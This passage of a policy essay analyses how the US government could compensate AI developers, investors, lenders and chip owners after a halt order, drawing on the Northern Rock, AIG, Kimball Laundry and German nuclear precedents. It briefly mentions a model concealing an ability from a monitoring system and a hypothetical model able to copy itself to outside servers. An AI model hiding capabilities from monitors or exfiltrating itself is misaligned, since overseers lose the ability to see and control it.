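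Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) takes a similar position. It rejects any "golden parachute" for executives or investors and would bring the highest salaries into line with those in the civil service. This plan is also meant for companies that investors have abandoned.

People who have thought hard about halting AI have written much less about compensation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a ban on large training runs that might last for decades. They acknowledged that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but their main proposal doesn't include a plan for sharing them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give countries 120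 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Owners would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not verify. The draft's rules on chips do not provide for paying the owners, so each country would presumably have to decide whether to do so.

Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models, which would spare developers much of the loss. But Kaplow found that exempting existing investments affects earlier decisions in the same way as paying equivalent compensation. Developers who expected an exemption would have a reason to finish training their largest models before the ban began. To avoid this, the government would need to choose a cut-off date earlier than the date it announced the plan.

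### Paying less when the developer was at fault

Congress could limit the damage to incentives by paying less, or nothing, when a developer's own conduct caused the danger. Suppose the developer in the example could halve the chance of a halt to 15% by spending another $10 million on safety. The table shows its expected profit under three rules. The refund also covers the added safety spending.

| Rule | Profit without safety work | Profit with safety work |
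|---|---|---|
| No compensation | –$9m | $0.5m |
| Refund after any halt | $21m | $17m |
| Refund only if the developer did the safety work | –$9m | $17m |

Without compensation, the developer does the safety work because the project would lose money if it didn't. An unconditional refund makes skipping the work more profitable. If the refund is paid only when the work is done, the developer does the work. Even then, investors would still fund some careful projects that leave the country worse off overall.

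Kaplow compared this approach to contributory negligence, a rule that denies damages to a victim whose own carelessness contributed to an accident. He thought it would be very hard to judge whether an investor had made the right decisions. A statute could set narrower tests, such as whether the developer broke a safety rule, hid test results, ignored a specific warning or delayed in obeying the order. It should not treat the halt itself as proof of fault, because a careful developer could also face one. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would allow a halt if a model concealed an ability from a monitoring system.

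If any breach cancelled the whole payment, a developer that discovered its own mistake would have a strong reason to hide it. Reducing the payment less for developers that report a problem promptly would give them a reason to come forward.

Congress would also have to decide whether a developer's fault should reduce what its creditors receive. Employees and small suppliers usually can't know about the danger or prevent it. Large lenders and cloud providers can demand safety tests before they commit billions of dollars, and they would have less reason to do so if the government paid them regardless. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 even though it had invested in Anthropic and nobody had promised to cover its losses. That is only one case, and an investor might hesitate to report a weakness if it expected a permanent halt.

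## Choosing the baseline and valuing the company

Before anyone can calculate a claimant's loss, the statute must set a baseline, which is an assumption about what would have happened without the government's action. A hypothetical example shows how much the calculated loss depends on the baseline. For simplicity, it ignores wages, taxes and court costs.

A developer has $20 billion in cash and chips that would sell for $15 billion. It owes $18 billion on a loan secured by the chips and has issued $12 billion of bonds. Its cloud supplier will have an $18 billion claim if the developer abandons the capacity it reserved. Investors value its shares at $300 billion. Its model weights would sell for $40 billion to a buyer allowed to use them, and for nothing if the government has sealed them.

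The government halts the company permanently and seals the weights. The company spends $8 billion of its cash on staff, security and lawyers during the halt and then closes, leaving $12 billion for its unsecured creditors. The table shows what the government would owe under each baseline.

| Baseline | Unsecured creditors would have received | Shares would have been worth | Payment to creditors | Payment to shareholders, if covered |
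|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation, weights sealed | $20bn | $0 | $8bn | $0 |
| Liquidation, weights saleable | $33bn | $27bn | $21bn | $27bn |
| Going concern, no order | $33bn | $300bn | $21bn | $300bn |
| Going concern, danger known to buyers | $25.2bn | $100bn | $13.2bn | $100bn |
| Money spent | $33bn | $50bn | $21bn | $50bn |

The bill could be $8 billion or $321 billion for the same company and the same order.

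### Liquidation value

Under the finance rule's baseline, the valuer assumes the company closed on the day of the order and a trustee sold its assets under chapter 7. The lender takes the $15 billion of chips and joins the unsecured creditors for the remaining $3 billion it is owed. In a finance receivership, the US Code defines that shortfall as the amount by which the debt exceeds the collateral's fair market value, so a dispute over the price of used chips would also affect the size of the unsecured debt.

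Including the bonds and the supplier's claim, unsecured debts total $33 billion. If the weights are sealed, these creditors share the $20 billion of cash and receive 61 cents on the dollar, and shareholders get nothing. The halt has used $8 billion of that cash, so the creditors actually receive 36 cents. The no-worse-off guarantee therefore requires an $8 billion top-up.

If a buyer may use the weights, the imagined sale raises another $40 billion, enough to pay creditors in full and leave shareholders $27 billion. The top-up owed to creditors is then $21 billion, which is $13 billion more than if the halt order still applies in the imagined liquidation. The finance rule does not settle whether the order applies, because its wording removes only the receiver from the imagined events. A drafter who copied that wording would probably leave the weights sealed, and officials could then reduce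 the guarantee by sealing them.

Creditors could also try to improve their position. If the bondholders heard rumours of a halt and obtained security over $12 billion of the cash, they would be repaid in full. The other creditors would share $8 billion for claims of $21 billion, or 38 cents on the dollar. The receiver could argue that an ordinary trustee would also have spent some of the missing $8 billion. If the valuer agreed that a trustee would have spent $3 billion, the top-up would fall to $5 billion.

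Even if nobody manipulates the figures, this solvent developer's bondholders lose money. They could expect the full $12 billion before the order, but have about $7.3 billion after the top-up.

### A going concern with no order

Another approach is to assume that the government never issued the order and the company carried on. Creditors would then have been paid in full. To conclude this, the valuer needs enough evidence that the company was comfortably solvent, but not a precise value for it. Shareholders' claims are much harder to value, because every dollar of error in valuing the company changes their payment by a dollar.

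A private company's valuation can come from the sale of a small stake. If an investor pays $3 billion for 1% of the shares, the price implies a value of $300 billion for the whole company. But that investor may have negotiated the right to be repaid before other shareholders, or may be a supplier that expects to recover the money through a cloud contract. A developer that feared a halt could arrange such a sale to increase its compensation claim.

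The market price may also include a discount for the risk of a halt. Suppose investors saw a 10% chance of an order that would leave them with nothing, and the market valued the shares at $300 billion. Without that risk, the shares would be worth about $333 billion. Paying that amount would compensate investors for a risk that had already lowered the price they paid. The statute should therefore require the company to be valued as if no order had been issued but investors had still believed one was possible.

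### A going concern whose danger is known to buyers

If a danger was secret, the share price before the order overstates what the order cost investors. Suppose the developer's engineers had found that its model could copy itself to outside servers. If buyers had known this, they might have seen a 40% chance of a repair that left the shares worth $250 billion, and a 60% chance that the company would have to withdraw the model and close, with its weights worthless. The shares would then have been worth $100 billion and the unsecured claims $25.2 billion. The danger would account for $200 billion of the shareholders' loss, and the order for the other $100 billion.

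This baseline comes closest to separating the two causes, but it needs careful drafting. A buyer who knows about a danger might still pay almost $300 billion if the harm would fall on strangers who could never sue, so the statute would have to require the valuer to assume that the company would withdraw an unsafe model or pay for the damage. If the valuer instead assumed that buyers expected a government halt, the calculation would be circular, because the more likely the halt was, the less it would appear to cost.

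Both sides would have reasons to distort the evidence. A developer could hide alarming test results to keep its valuation high, so the valuer should assume that buyers had seen its internal tests. Officials could exaggerate the danger to reduce the compensation owed. New evidence may also appear after the halt. Shareholders would want the valuer to count a finding that the model had been harmless, and the government would want the valuer to count a finding that it could not be repaired. The same rule should apply to both.

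### Money spent

A valuer can avoid forecasts by adding up what investors put in. If shareholders contributed $50 billion, they get $50 billion back. Lenders recover what they lent, and the supplier recovers what it spent on capacity for the developer, which is at least $18 billion under the table's assumptions.

Bank records make this baseline the easiest to apply, but they can overstate what investors risked when those investors are also suppliers. A cloud company could buy $5 billion of shares and take the money back through inflated charges for computing. The developer's books would show $5 billion of investment and $5 billion of spending, although the supplier had risked very little. New Consensus's standard, which covers only tangible infrastructure and proven intellectual property, would exclude some of this inflated spending.

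Refunds would also treat shareholders unevenly. Someone who bought shares from an employee at the $300 billion valuation gave no money to the company. If a $50 billion refund were divided equally among all shares, that buyer would recover about 17 cents on the dollar, while an early investor might receive many times what they invested.

### Northern Rock and AIG

A legislature can decide the result of a valuation through its instructions to the valuer, as happened with Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. In 2007 the bank could no longer borrow enough in the financial markets, and the Bank of England lent it money to keep it open. News of its trouble set off a run, and depositors withdrew £4.45 billion, about a fifth of retail deposits. The government nationalised the bank on February 22, 2008. The shares had been trading at 90 pence, which valued the company at about £379 million, according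 to the European Court of Human Rights in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012).

Parliament promised shareholders the value of their shares, but required an independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its financial support and would provide no more. The Treasury's compensation order also required the valuer to assume that the bank could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. The valuer concluded that the shares were worth nothing.

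Northern Rock's balance sheet still showed £1.63 billion of shareholders' funds, so the meaning of "withdrawn" mattered. In the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), the investment firm Harbinger argued that the valuer should assume only that the Bank of England had demanded repayment. Administrators could then have sold the bank's assets gradually, over perhaps five years, with enough left to pay preference shareholders in full and ordinary shareholders a little. The valuer had instead assumed that Northern Rock had already repaid about £25.3 billion in cash by selling assets just before nationalisation. On the balance sheet's figures, a discount of just over 6% on the assets sold would have wiped out the shareholders' funds.

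The Upper Tribunal accepted the valuer's reading. The Court of Appeal later upheld the valuation (Brick Court Chambers, *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation*, 2013).

Shareholders had separately challenged the assumptions themselves as a breach of their human rights. They argued that the government expected to make a profit on the bank, had charged high interest on its loans and had failed as a regulator. They also argued that someone who saves a perishable asset deserves a reward but not ownership of it. The High Court distinguished a law that provides no payment for a valuable asset from a law that requires a valuer to make certain assumptions, according to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP & Ors v Treasury Commissioners* (2009). The Court of Appeal agreed that the assumptions were lawful because they put shareholders in the position they would have been in without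 the rescue. The shareholders also lost at the European Court of Human Rights.

Some shareholders had bought during the rescue. SRM, an investment fund, became the largest shareholder through purchases between September 14, 2007, when the authorities approved the first loan, and February 12, 2008. Paying the market price would have rewarded SRM for value that public loans had preserved. But the nil award also applied to about 150,000 small shareholders, including employees and people who had received shares as depositors when the bank first became a company.

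The assumption of insolvency was reasonable for Northern Rock, because the only two private bids for the bank depended on continued public support. It would be false for a developer that was paying its debts from private money. A hostile legislature could still write the same assumption into an AI statute, and investors promised "the value of the shares" would then receive nothing.

The baseline also decided the trial over the 2008 rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG). The government took 79.9% of AIG's equity in return for a Federal Reserve loan, and Starr International, a large shareholder, sued on behalf of itself and more than 274,000 others. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015), Judge Wheeler of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares. He also found that the government had treated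 AIG much more harshly than other troubled companies and had made $22.7 billion from the stake.

Starr still received nothing. The judge reasoned that compensation depends on what the owner lost, and that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. The shareholders were therefore better off with the fifth of the company they kept.

That reasoning assumes there was no rescue at all. If the judge had removed only the unlawful demand for shares, AIG would have had its loan and the shareholders would have kept their full stake. The government could have replied that it would never have lent on those terms. Both comparisons are defensible, and they differ by more than $20 billion.

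The appeal did not settle which was right. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the claims over the government's stake belonged to AIG, so its shareholders could not bring them. The court cancelled the finding of illegality and did not rule on the damages. However, it had already applied a similar test in a 2014 case about car dealers, and the US Court of Federal Claims relied on that case. The government had required General Motors and Chrysler to drop some dealers as a condition of rescuing the two companies. The dealers had to allege that their franchises would have kept some value without government intervention in order to bring a takings claim.

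This test would help a solvent developer, whose shares would have been worth $300 billion without the order. But if officials could show that the model would soon have caused a disaster and bankrupted the company, the government could use the same test to argue that the order cost shareholders nothing. The model's danger would then affect the award even if Congress had chosen the simple going-concern baseline.

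### A laundry closed for three years

A temporary halt needs a different calculation, because the company gets its business back. The main precedent is the US Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family's laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and ran it for military personnel until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and about $46,000 for damage to the plant and machinery. The trial court refused to let the jury consider the lost customers.

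The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government must also pay for the temporary loss of the laundry's going-concern value, if the company could prove it had any. This applied even though the Army had no use for the laundry's customers. Owners who lose their land permanently can usually move their business elsewhere, and courts do not compensate them for the disruption. But the laundry's owners could not reasonably buy a second plant when the Army might return the first one at any time.

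The Court set limits on the amount. Only value that could pass to a buyer counts, so an owner's personal attachment to a business is excluded. The company must also prove that the intangible value exists, whereas courts presume that land and buildings are worth something. The Court suggested looking for earnings above a normal return on the physical property. The laundry earned about $39,400 a year, which was 6% of $650,000, the property's value according to the company's own evidence. If 6% was a normal return, the customers added almost nothing. But a government expert had valued the property at only $455,000, on which a 6% return would be $27,300. That lower valuation helped the laundry's case, because it left about $12,000 a year of extra earnings that could be attributed to the customers.

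An AI developer might face the same trade-off. A lower price for its chips would leave more of its earnings attributable to its model weights.

For a temporary loss, the Court suggested estimating what the customers would have contributed to earnings while the Army held the plant. This method could undercompensate an AI developer. Suppose a new model would earn $8 billion in its first year and $4 billion in its second, before becoming obsolete. A halt lasting the whole first year lets rivals catch up, so the model earns only $1 billion in its second. The developer has lost $11 billion but would receive only $8 billion, because the method counts only earnings lost during the halt.

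An alternative is to compare the company's value before and after the halt. The US Supreme Court rejected that method in *Kimball* because an owner whose property kept its market value would receive nothing. A fast-growing developer could have the same problem, because its shares might rise during a halt but by less than they would have without one. Congress could instead cover earnings lost during the halt and for a fixed period afterwards. *Kimball* would be a guide only to the amount, since the Army had seized the laundry's plant.

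### Value created by the government's own demand

Sometimes the government raises the price of the property it takes. In March 1942 a man named Cors paid $2,875 for a worn-out steam tug, the *MacArthur*, and spent about $5,700 repairing it. The government requisitioned it in October to heat fuel oil for warships and offered $9,000. A lower court awarded $15,500, the price it thought the tug would have sold for in New York, and found that $5,000 of this came from wartime traffic and the government's need for vessels.

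In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the government need not pay what it called "hold-up value", the part of the price that the government's own urgent demand had created. The owner, Cors, could keep any increase that came from the repairs or a general rise in prices. The justices sent the case back because the lower court had not separated the government's demand from that of private shipping. Four justices dissented (Muir, *Constitutional Law*).

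The rule would matter most if the government took a developer's models or computing capacity for its own use. If the armed forces had been buying so much computing capacity that its price doubled, a valuer would have to work out how much of the rise came from purchases by the military and how much from purchases by private AI companies. The evidence might be no clearer than it was for tugs.

*Cors* may also help in using share prices to value the developer. The majority wanted to exclude speculation about what the government could be forced to pay. A promise of full compensation might raise the developer's value from $300 billion to $333 billion. By the logic of *Cors*, the valuer should leave out the extra $33 billion. However, the case was about a boat, and no court has applied it to such a promise.

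A matching rule for falls in price seems fair. Suppose news of a planned halt leaked and the total value of the developer's shares fell from $300 billion to $210 billion before the order. If the valuer used the price on the day before the order, the government would pay $90 billion less because of a leak that may have come from its own officials.

### Pricing weights that nobody trades

Developers rarely sell the weights of their best models outright, so a valuer would have few past prices to go by. *Kimball* allows other evidence when property is rarely sold, including the property's value to its present owner as a sign of what another owner might pay.

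One method is to forecast what the weights would earn after the cost of running and selling the model, and to discount later earnings for risk and delay. Suppose the weights in the example would earn $32 billion in the first year, $12 billion in the second and $5 billion in the third. At a discount rate of 15%, they are worth about $40 billion. The weights lose value quickly if nobody can use them, because the most profitable months come first.

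| Delay before a buyer can use the weights | Value of the weights | Left for shareholders in a liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40bn | $27bn |
| Six months | $28bn | $15bn |
| One year | $14bn | $1bn |

A year's delay would therefore remove nearly all of the shareholders' $27 billion, even if the government eventually permitted a sale. Sealed weights may also have some value. A buyer who saw a one-in-ten chance of release after six months might pay up to $2.8 billion for them. Creditors in the sealed-weights liquidation would then receive 69 cents on the dollar instead of 61.

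The forecast depends on who the imagined buyer is. A buyer needs chips and engineers to use the weights, and in this example the lender has taken the chips. A rival developer has both, but it also has its own models and may want the weights less than a company with no models would. According to the US Supreme Court, the imagined buyer should not have the owner's peculiarities or the government's special opportunities. A valuer following that approach would ignore the extra price an intelligence agency might pay for a model's ability to break into computers. The valuer should also ignore what criminals would pay for that ability, since a lawful seller could not accept their money.

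Replacement cost is another possible measure. In *Kimball*, the Court accepted that money spent on winning customers could be evidence of value, in proportion to its lasting effect. A developer could likewise submit its training bills as evidence. But if a competitor could now train an equally good model for $3 billion, few buyers would pay much more than that for the old weights, even if the developer had spent $10 billion. The main exception would be a buyer that could not wait for a new model to be trained.

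### Valuations that move by hundreds of billions

Valuing the whole company avoids having to price the weights separately, but the company's value can also be hard to establish. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, they had no public market, and the filing left the expected price blank. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, while other accounts gave $1.4 trillion. The $600 billion between the lowest and highest figures is twice the value of the shares in the invented example.

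The company's accounts would not be enough to determine its value. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Tully traced most of it to changes in the value of convertible notes, which are debts that holders can exchange for shares. These notes usually rise in value with the shares, so a company can report a huge loss because investors value it more highly. Excluding those changes and several other items, including pay in shares, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion.

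A stock market listing would provide a daily price, but the choice of day could still change the award by billions of dollars. In the AIG case, two valuers used share prices of $2.05 and $2.29 for September 16, 2008, and valued the government's stake at $23 billion and $24.5 billion. Starr's expert used the September 24 price of $3.31 and arrived at about $35.4 billion. By then AIG was receiving government money, so the later price probably included some of the benefit of the rescue.

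For a listed developer, Congress could use the average share price over several months, ending before officials first told the company they were considering a halt. One day's panic or one well-timed purchase would then have little effect. An average would understate the company's value in a boom and overstate it in a slump, but both sides could calculate it within hours of an order.

A private developer has no daily share price to average. Congress could require it to file an independent valuation every year and base compensation on the latest one if a halt occurs. The developer would still want a high figure and could look for a valuer willing to give one. If it also had to pay into a compensation fund in proportion to its stated value, an inflated valuation would cost it money every year in which no halt occurred.

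## Chips and data centres left without their planned use

A halted developer may not own the chips and data centres it uses, so a halt order can cost money to companies not named in it, such as a cloud provider with empty servers or a lender whose only security is used chips. Stranded compute is compute that someone has paid for or promised and that a halt leaves without its planned use. Its owners' losses depend mainly on whether anyone else is allowed to use it, and at what price.

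### Who owns the compute

A developer can buy chips, rent them from a cloud company, or lease them from a special-purpose company set up only to borrow money, buy particular equipment and collect the rent. Anthropic relies heavily on renting and leasing. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). It also rents from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) cites SpaceX's share prospectus for those terms.

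A cloud company that loses a customer still has its servers and its other business. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it could use its compute for its own AI models or rent it to outsiders (quoted in Willison, 2026), so it might quickly find another use for Anthropic's share. A special-purpose company has no other business, so its lenders depend on one tenant and on what the equipment would fetch without that tenant.

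### The chip lease agreed in June 2026

In early June 2026, Smalera described a financing of roughly $36 billion, not yet complete, to buy Google's AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic. On June 9 the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced the final deal, $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The owner of the deal's special-purpose company put in about $800 million more, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

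The special-purpose company buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt with interest. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expected them to have released around $24 billion by summer 2027. Holders of the $30 billion of senior notes get their money back before holders of the $4.5 billion of junior notes.

Broadcom, which helps design TPUs, guarantees the senior notes but not the junior ones. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers what the senior noteholders are still owed. In its June quarterly report, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. That exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

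Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) set out a second chip lease for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom again supports the chips' resale value for the senior lenders. It is also a direct creditor, because it accepts notes from Anthropic in place of rent under a separate lease. Rijo reported that these notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

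### Which party a halt would hit first

Anthropic would still owe rent on idle chips after a halt order, because the order would not by itself end a lease. Its shareholders would therefore take the first loss. Anthropic's cash reserves would let it keep paying for some time, and the special-purpose company would lose its income only if Anthropic defaulted.

The table shows who would lose what in the June deal if Anthropic defaulted after the lenders had released all the money but before it had repaid any of the debt. The figures leave out unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

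| Racks sell for | Owner loses | Junior noteholders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior noteholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $0.8bn | $2.5bn | nothing | nothing |
| $15bn | $0.8bn | $4.5bn | $15bn | nothing |
| nothing | $0.8bn | $4.5bn | $29bn | $1bn |

The owner takes the first losses after a default, but Broadcom could lose by far the most. The outcome in the bottom row would probably occur only if a government seized the racks or banned anyone from using them.

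A rule copied from finance would protect the halted company's own creditors. These include the special-purpose company, because Anthropic owes it rent, but not the noteholders, who hold the special-purpose company's debt. A guarantor that pays a debt can usually take over the lender's claim. Without careful drafting, several parties could claim for the same idle racks.

Broadcom would have a weak case for public money. It gave the guarantee in order to sell more chips, and it knew a good deal about the risk. In April it told investors that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", according to capefearadvisors. In its June report, it warned that it might have to stop selling to a customer that became subject to export restrictions or that the government labelled a supply-chain risk, both of which happened to Anthropic in 2026.

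The buildings have a separate chain of contracts. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Forkast, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a similar arrangement in Texas, where Google guarantees billions of dollars of lease and electricity commitments. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, so it could lose money from a halt as both a shareholder and a guarantor.

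### What other users could take over

Nvidia's chips are the easiest to rent to someone else, because most AI developers already have software that runs on them. TPUs have fewer potential users. Google could run its own models on them, but an outside company might have to adapt its software. Broadcom's newer accelerators may be even harder to rent out, because Broadcom customises them for particular developers.

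A new tenant could still use a data centre's power connection, which cannot be moved. Epoch AI pointed out that a data-centre site gets much of its value from its grid connection, permits and equipment, which take a long time to assemble. While power is scarce, another developer might gladly take over the whole site. The building will need new chips anyway, because its lease lasts much longer than the chip leases. Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, and Anthropic has leased a site in Kentucky for twenty, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

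Lenders to half-built data centres are in the worst position. Fluidstack starts paying rent only when a building is ready, and Google's support at Lake Mariner begins only when the lease does. A halt during construction could leave lenders with an unfinished building, no rent and only the site developer's promise to complete it.

The scope of the order probably matters more than the type of equipment. Rivals may compete for the spare capacity if government halts one developer, but even standard Nvidia chips may stand idle if it halts every developer. If it bans only training, owners could use their training chips to run existing models, but rents would fall because they would all do so at once. The June 2026 order may have stranded very little compute, because Anthropic could use the same kind of capacity to serve its other models.

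### Evidence on rents, resale and useful life

The largest published rental contracts do not give a clear price per chip. The SpaceX contract covers capacity at two data centres, according to the company's prospectus, but Smalera described it as exclusive access to one, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips drawing 300 megawatts. On that description, the rent of $1.25 billion a month would be nearly $7.80 per chip per hour. The true price is probably much lower, because the rent also covers capacity at the second data centre. Few tenants would pay $15 billion a year to rent 300 megawatts of racks that they could buy for at most about $10.5 billion at the price in the TPU deal.

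Resale values are even harder to find. In July, capefearadvisors compared the companies' filings on the TPU deal and found no figure for what the racks would sell for after use. Interest rates offer an indirect clue. Most of the senior notes pay 5.75%, while the junior notes, which have no guarantee and rank behind the senior notes for repayment, pay 8.5%. On $24 billion of debt, the difference is $660 million a year in interest. It evidently reflects the value lenders place on the extra protection, but it also reflects their doubts about Anthropic, so it does not isolate their view of used chips.

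Companies disagree about how long the equipment lasts. In early 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years at about the same time. These are accounting estimates, and a chip that still works in its fifth year may earn little if newer chips do the same job with less electricity. The five-year term of the TPU lease is better evidence of how long investors were willing to rely on one generation of chips.

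There is so little public information about compute rents that each side in a compensation case could choose the price that suits it. Congress could require large compute owners to report the rents they charge confidentially every quarter, so that a valuer would have real prices from before the halt.

### A formula from electricity regulation

The US electricity regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, dealt with a similar loss in its Order 888 of 1996. The order made utilities open their transmission lines to competitors. Wholesale customers, such as town-owned power companies, could then switch supplier and leave their old utility with power stations it had built to serve them. The Commission let the utility charge a departing customer for the difference:

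*Stranded cost = (expected annual revenue – annual market value) × length of the obligation*

Expected revenue was the customer's average annual payment over the previous three years. Market value was what the utility could earn each year by selling the power to someone else. The length of the obligation was how long the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer.

Suppose a company owns chips that it expected to rent to a developer for $10 billion a year for three years. After a halt, other tenants will pay only $6 billion a year, so the owner loses $4 billion a year, or $12 billion in total. If a wider halt cuts rents to $2 billion a year, the total loss is $24 billion. Discounted at 10% a year, with each year's loss falling at the end of the year, these totals are about $9.9 billion and $19.9 billion.

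The basic formula also assumes that a new tenant moves in at once. If the chips sit idle for six months and then rent for $6 billion a year, the loss rises from $12 billion to $15 billion. The valuer should subtract what the owner saves on electricity while the chips are idle.

The length of the obligation could change the result most. Under Order 888, if a contract let the customer leave after giving notice, the Commission presumed that the utility had no reasonable expectation of keeping the customer beyond the notice period, though the utility could try to prove otherwise. Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. Under the Commission's approach, SpaceX could claim about $3.75 billion if its chips earned nothing during those 90 days, rather than the contract's headline value of nearly $45 billion.

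Order 888 also had a useful check on the utility's estimate of market value. A customer who thought the estimate was too low could take over selling the released power. An AI statute could give the body that pays compensation the same option. If the owner claimed that no tenant would pay more than $2 billion a year, that body could find one willing to pay $6 billion.

The formula measures a loss but does not justify making anybody pay for it. An electricity customer chose to leave and could compare the charge with the savings from a cheaper supplier, whereas a halted developer did not choose to stop.

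### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's exit from nuclear power is the closest precedent for a state closing a hazardous industry early and paying for part of the loss. A 2002 law set how much more electricity each reactor could produce and let companies transfer these allowances between plants. In late 2010 a new government raised the allowances by enough for reactors to run an average of 12 more years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the same government cancelled the increase and set a closing date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022. The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

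In December 2016 the Court upheld most of the law. The judges found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property. They also held that parliament could respond to the public's changed view of nuclear risk, even though nobody had found a new danger in German reactors. The state owed nothing for most of the output added in 2010, which the companies had received through a political decision rather than their own investment.

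But the Court required a remedy for two kinds of loss. RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of their 2002 allowances in their own plants before the closing dates. Between late October 2010 and mid-March 2011, some companies had also spent money on their reactors because of the extension, and the government's reversal made that spending worthless.

Parliament first tried to remedy this with a 2018 amendment that required companies to try to sell their unused allowances to other operators on reasonable terms before claiming compensation. In 2020 the Court held that the amendment had never come into force, because the European Commission had not issued a decision it depended on. The judges also objected that companies would have had to negotiate without knowing which terms officials would later accept as reasonable. In March 2021 the government settled with four companies for about €2.4 billion,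 and they dropped their lawsuits. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, mostly or entirely for output they could no longer produce.

The Court's treatment of wasted investment would apply well to AI. The Court protected companies that had spent money because the government had just encouraged them to, but only for the few months when they could rely on that policy. A developer would likewise have a good claim if it built a data centre after officials had promised not to halt its model, but not if it had simply expected the AI boom to continue.

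The ruling on lost output is harder to apply to AI developers because no US law has guaranteed them a fixed amount of computing. German judges can also require compensation for a restriction that falls short of expropriation. In the United States, a developer that cannot prove a taking usually gets nothing, so Congress would have to pass a law to provide compensation for such restrictions.

Unlike a closed reactor, which nobody could rent for another purpose, a halted developer's chips may be usable by another company. The German dispute lasted ten years, twice the length of the TPU lease. A similar delay would leave an AI claimant waiting for money long after the chips had lost their value.

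### Options for a compensation rule

Congress could require owners to look for another tenant and reduce their compensation by what a reasonable search would have earned, whether or not they searched. The German case suggests the law should define a reasonable search in advance. For example, an owner might have to advertise the chips for 30 days and accept the best lawful offer that covered its running costs.

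Such a duty could undermine the halt if the new tenant trained an equally dangerous model. The statute would then have to limit tenants, perhaps to scientific computing and models that officials had already approved. Each restriction would leave fewer possible tenants and raise the compensation. In the invented example, if the restrictions cut rents from $6 billion to $2 billion a year, they would add $12 billion to the compensation.

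A cut-off date would deny compensation for money spent after investors had fair warning. Order 888 used such a date. Its formula covered contracts signed by July 11, 1994, when the Commission published its first proposal, and utilities that signed later had to write their own exit terms. In the TPU deal, if the cut-off fell after lenders had released $15 billion, they would release the remaining $19.5 billion at their own risk. Some lenders may already have made binding promises to release it, and holding them to those promises without any cover would be harsh. But if the law covered every earlier promise, developers would rush to sign large contracts before the date. Congress could compromise by covering a promise only for the first few months after the cut-off. It should probably also cover the cost of finishing a nearly complete building, if the finished building would rent for enough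 to reduce the total loss.

Government could also buy the idle chips and control where they go, which matters if officials fear that someone will use them for secret training. But buying them does not eliminate the loss. Chips that can earn $2 billion a year for three years are worth $6 billion before discounting. If the government pays that price, the owner who expected $30 billion still loses $24 billion, and if it pays the full $30 billion, the public bears that loss instead. A purchase saves money overall only if the government has a better use for the chips than anybody else, such as medical research that would otherwise need new equipment.

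The narrowest option is to protect only secured lenders, on the theory that they accepted a low return for safety. It would leave out the builders and small suppliers at an unfinished site, who may be less able to absorb a loss than an investment fund. Its cost would depend on whether private guarantors pay first. If the racks sold for $15 billion, the noteholders would be $19.5 billion short. The government would owe all of that if it paid before Broadcom, but $4.5 billion if Broadcom paid first. That $4.5 billion would all go to junior noteholders who had charged 8.5% interest partly for taking this risk.

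## Cloud contracts after a halt

Many developers rent cloud capacity under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay whether or not they use it. If a halt order leaves the servers idle, contract law determines whether the developer must keep paying. If the developer then fails, insolvency law determines how much of the unpaid price the supplier can claim, and a larger claim leaves less for other creditors.

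### What Anthropic has promised to pay

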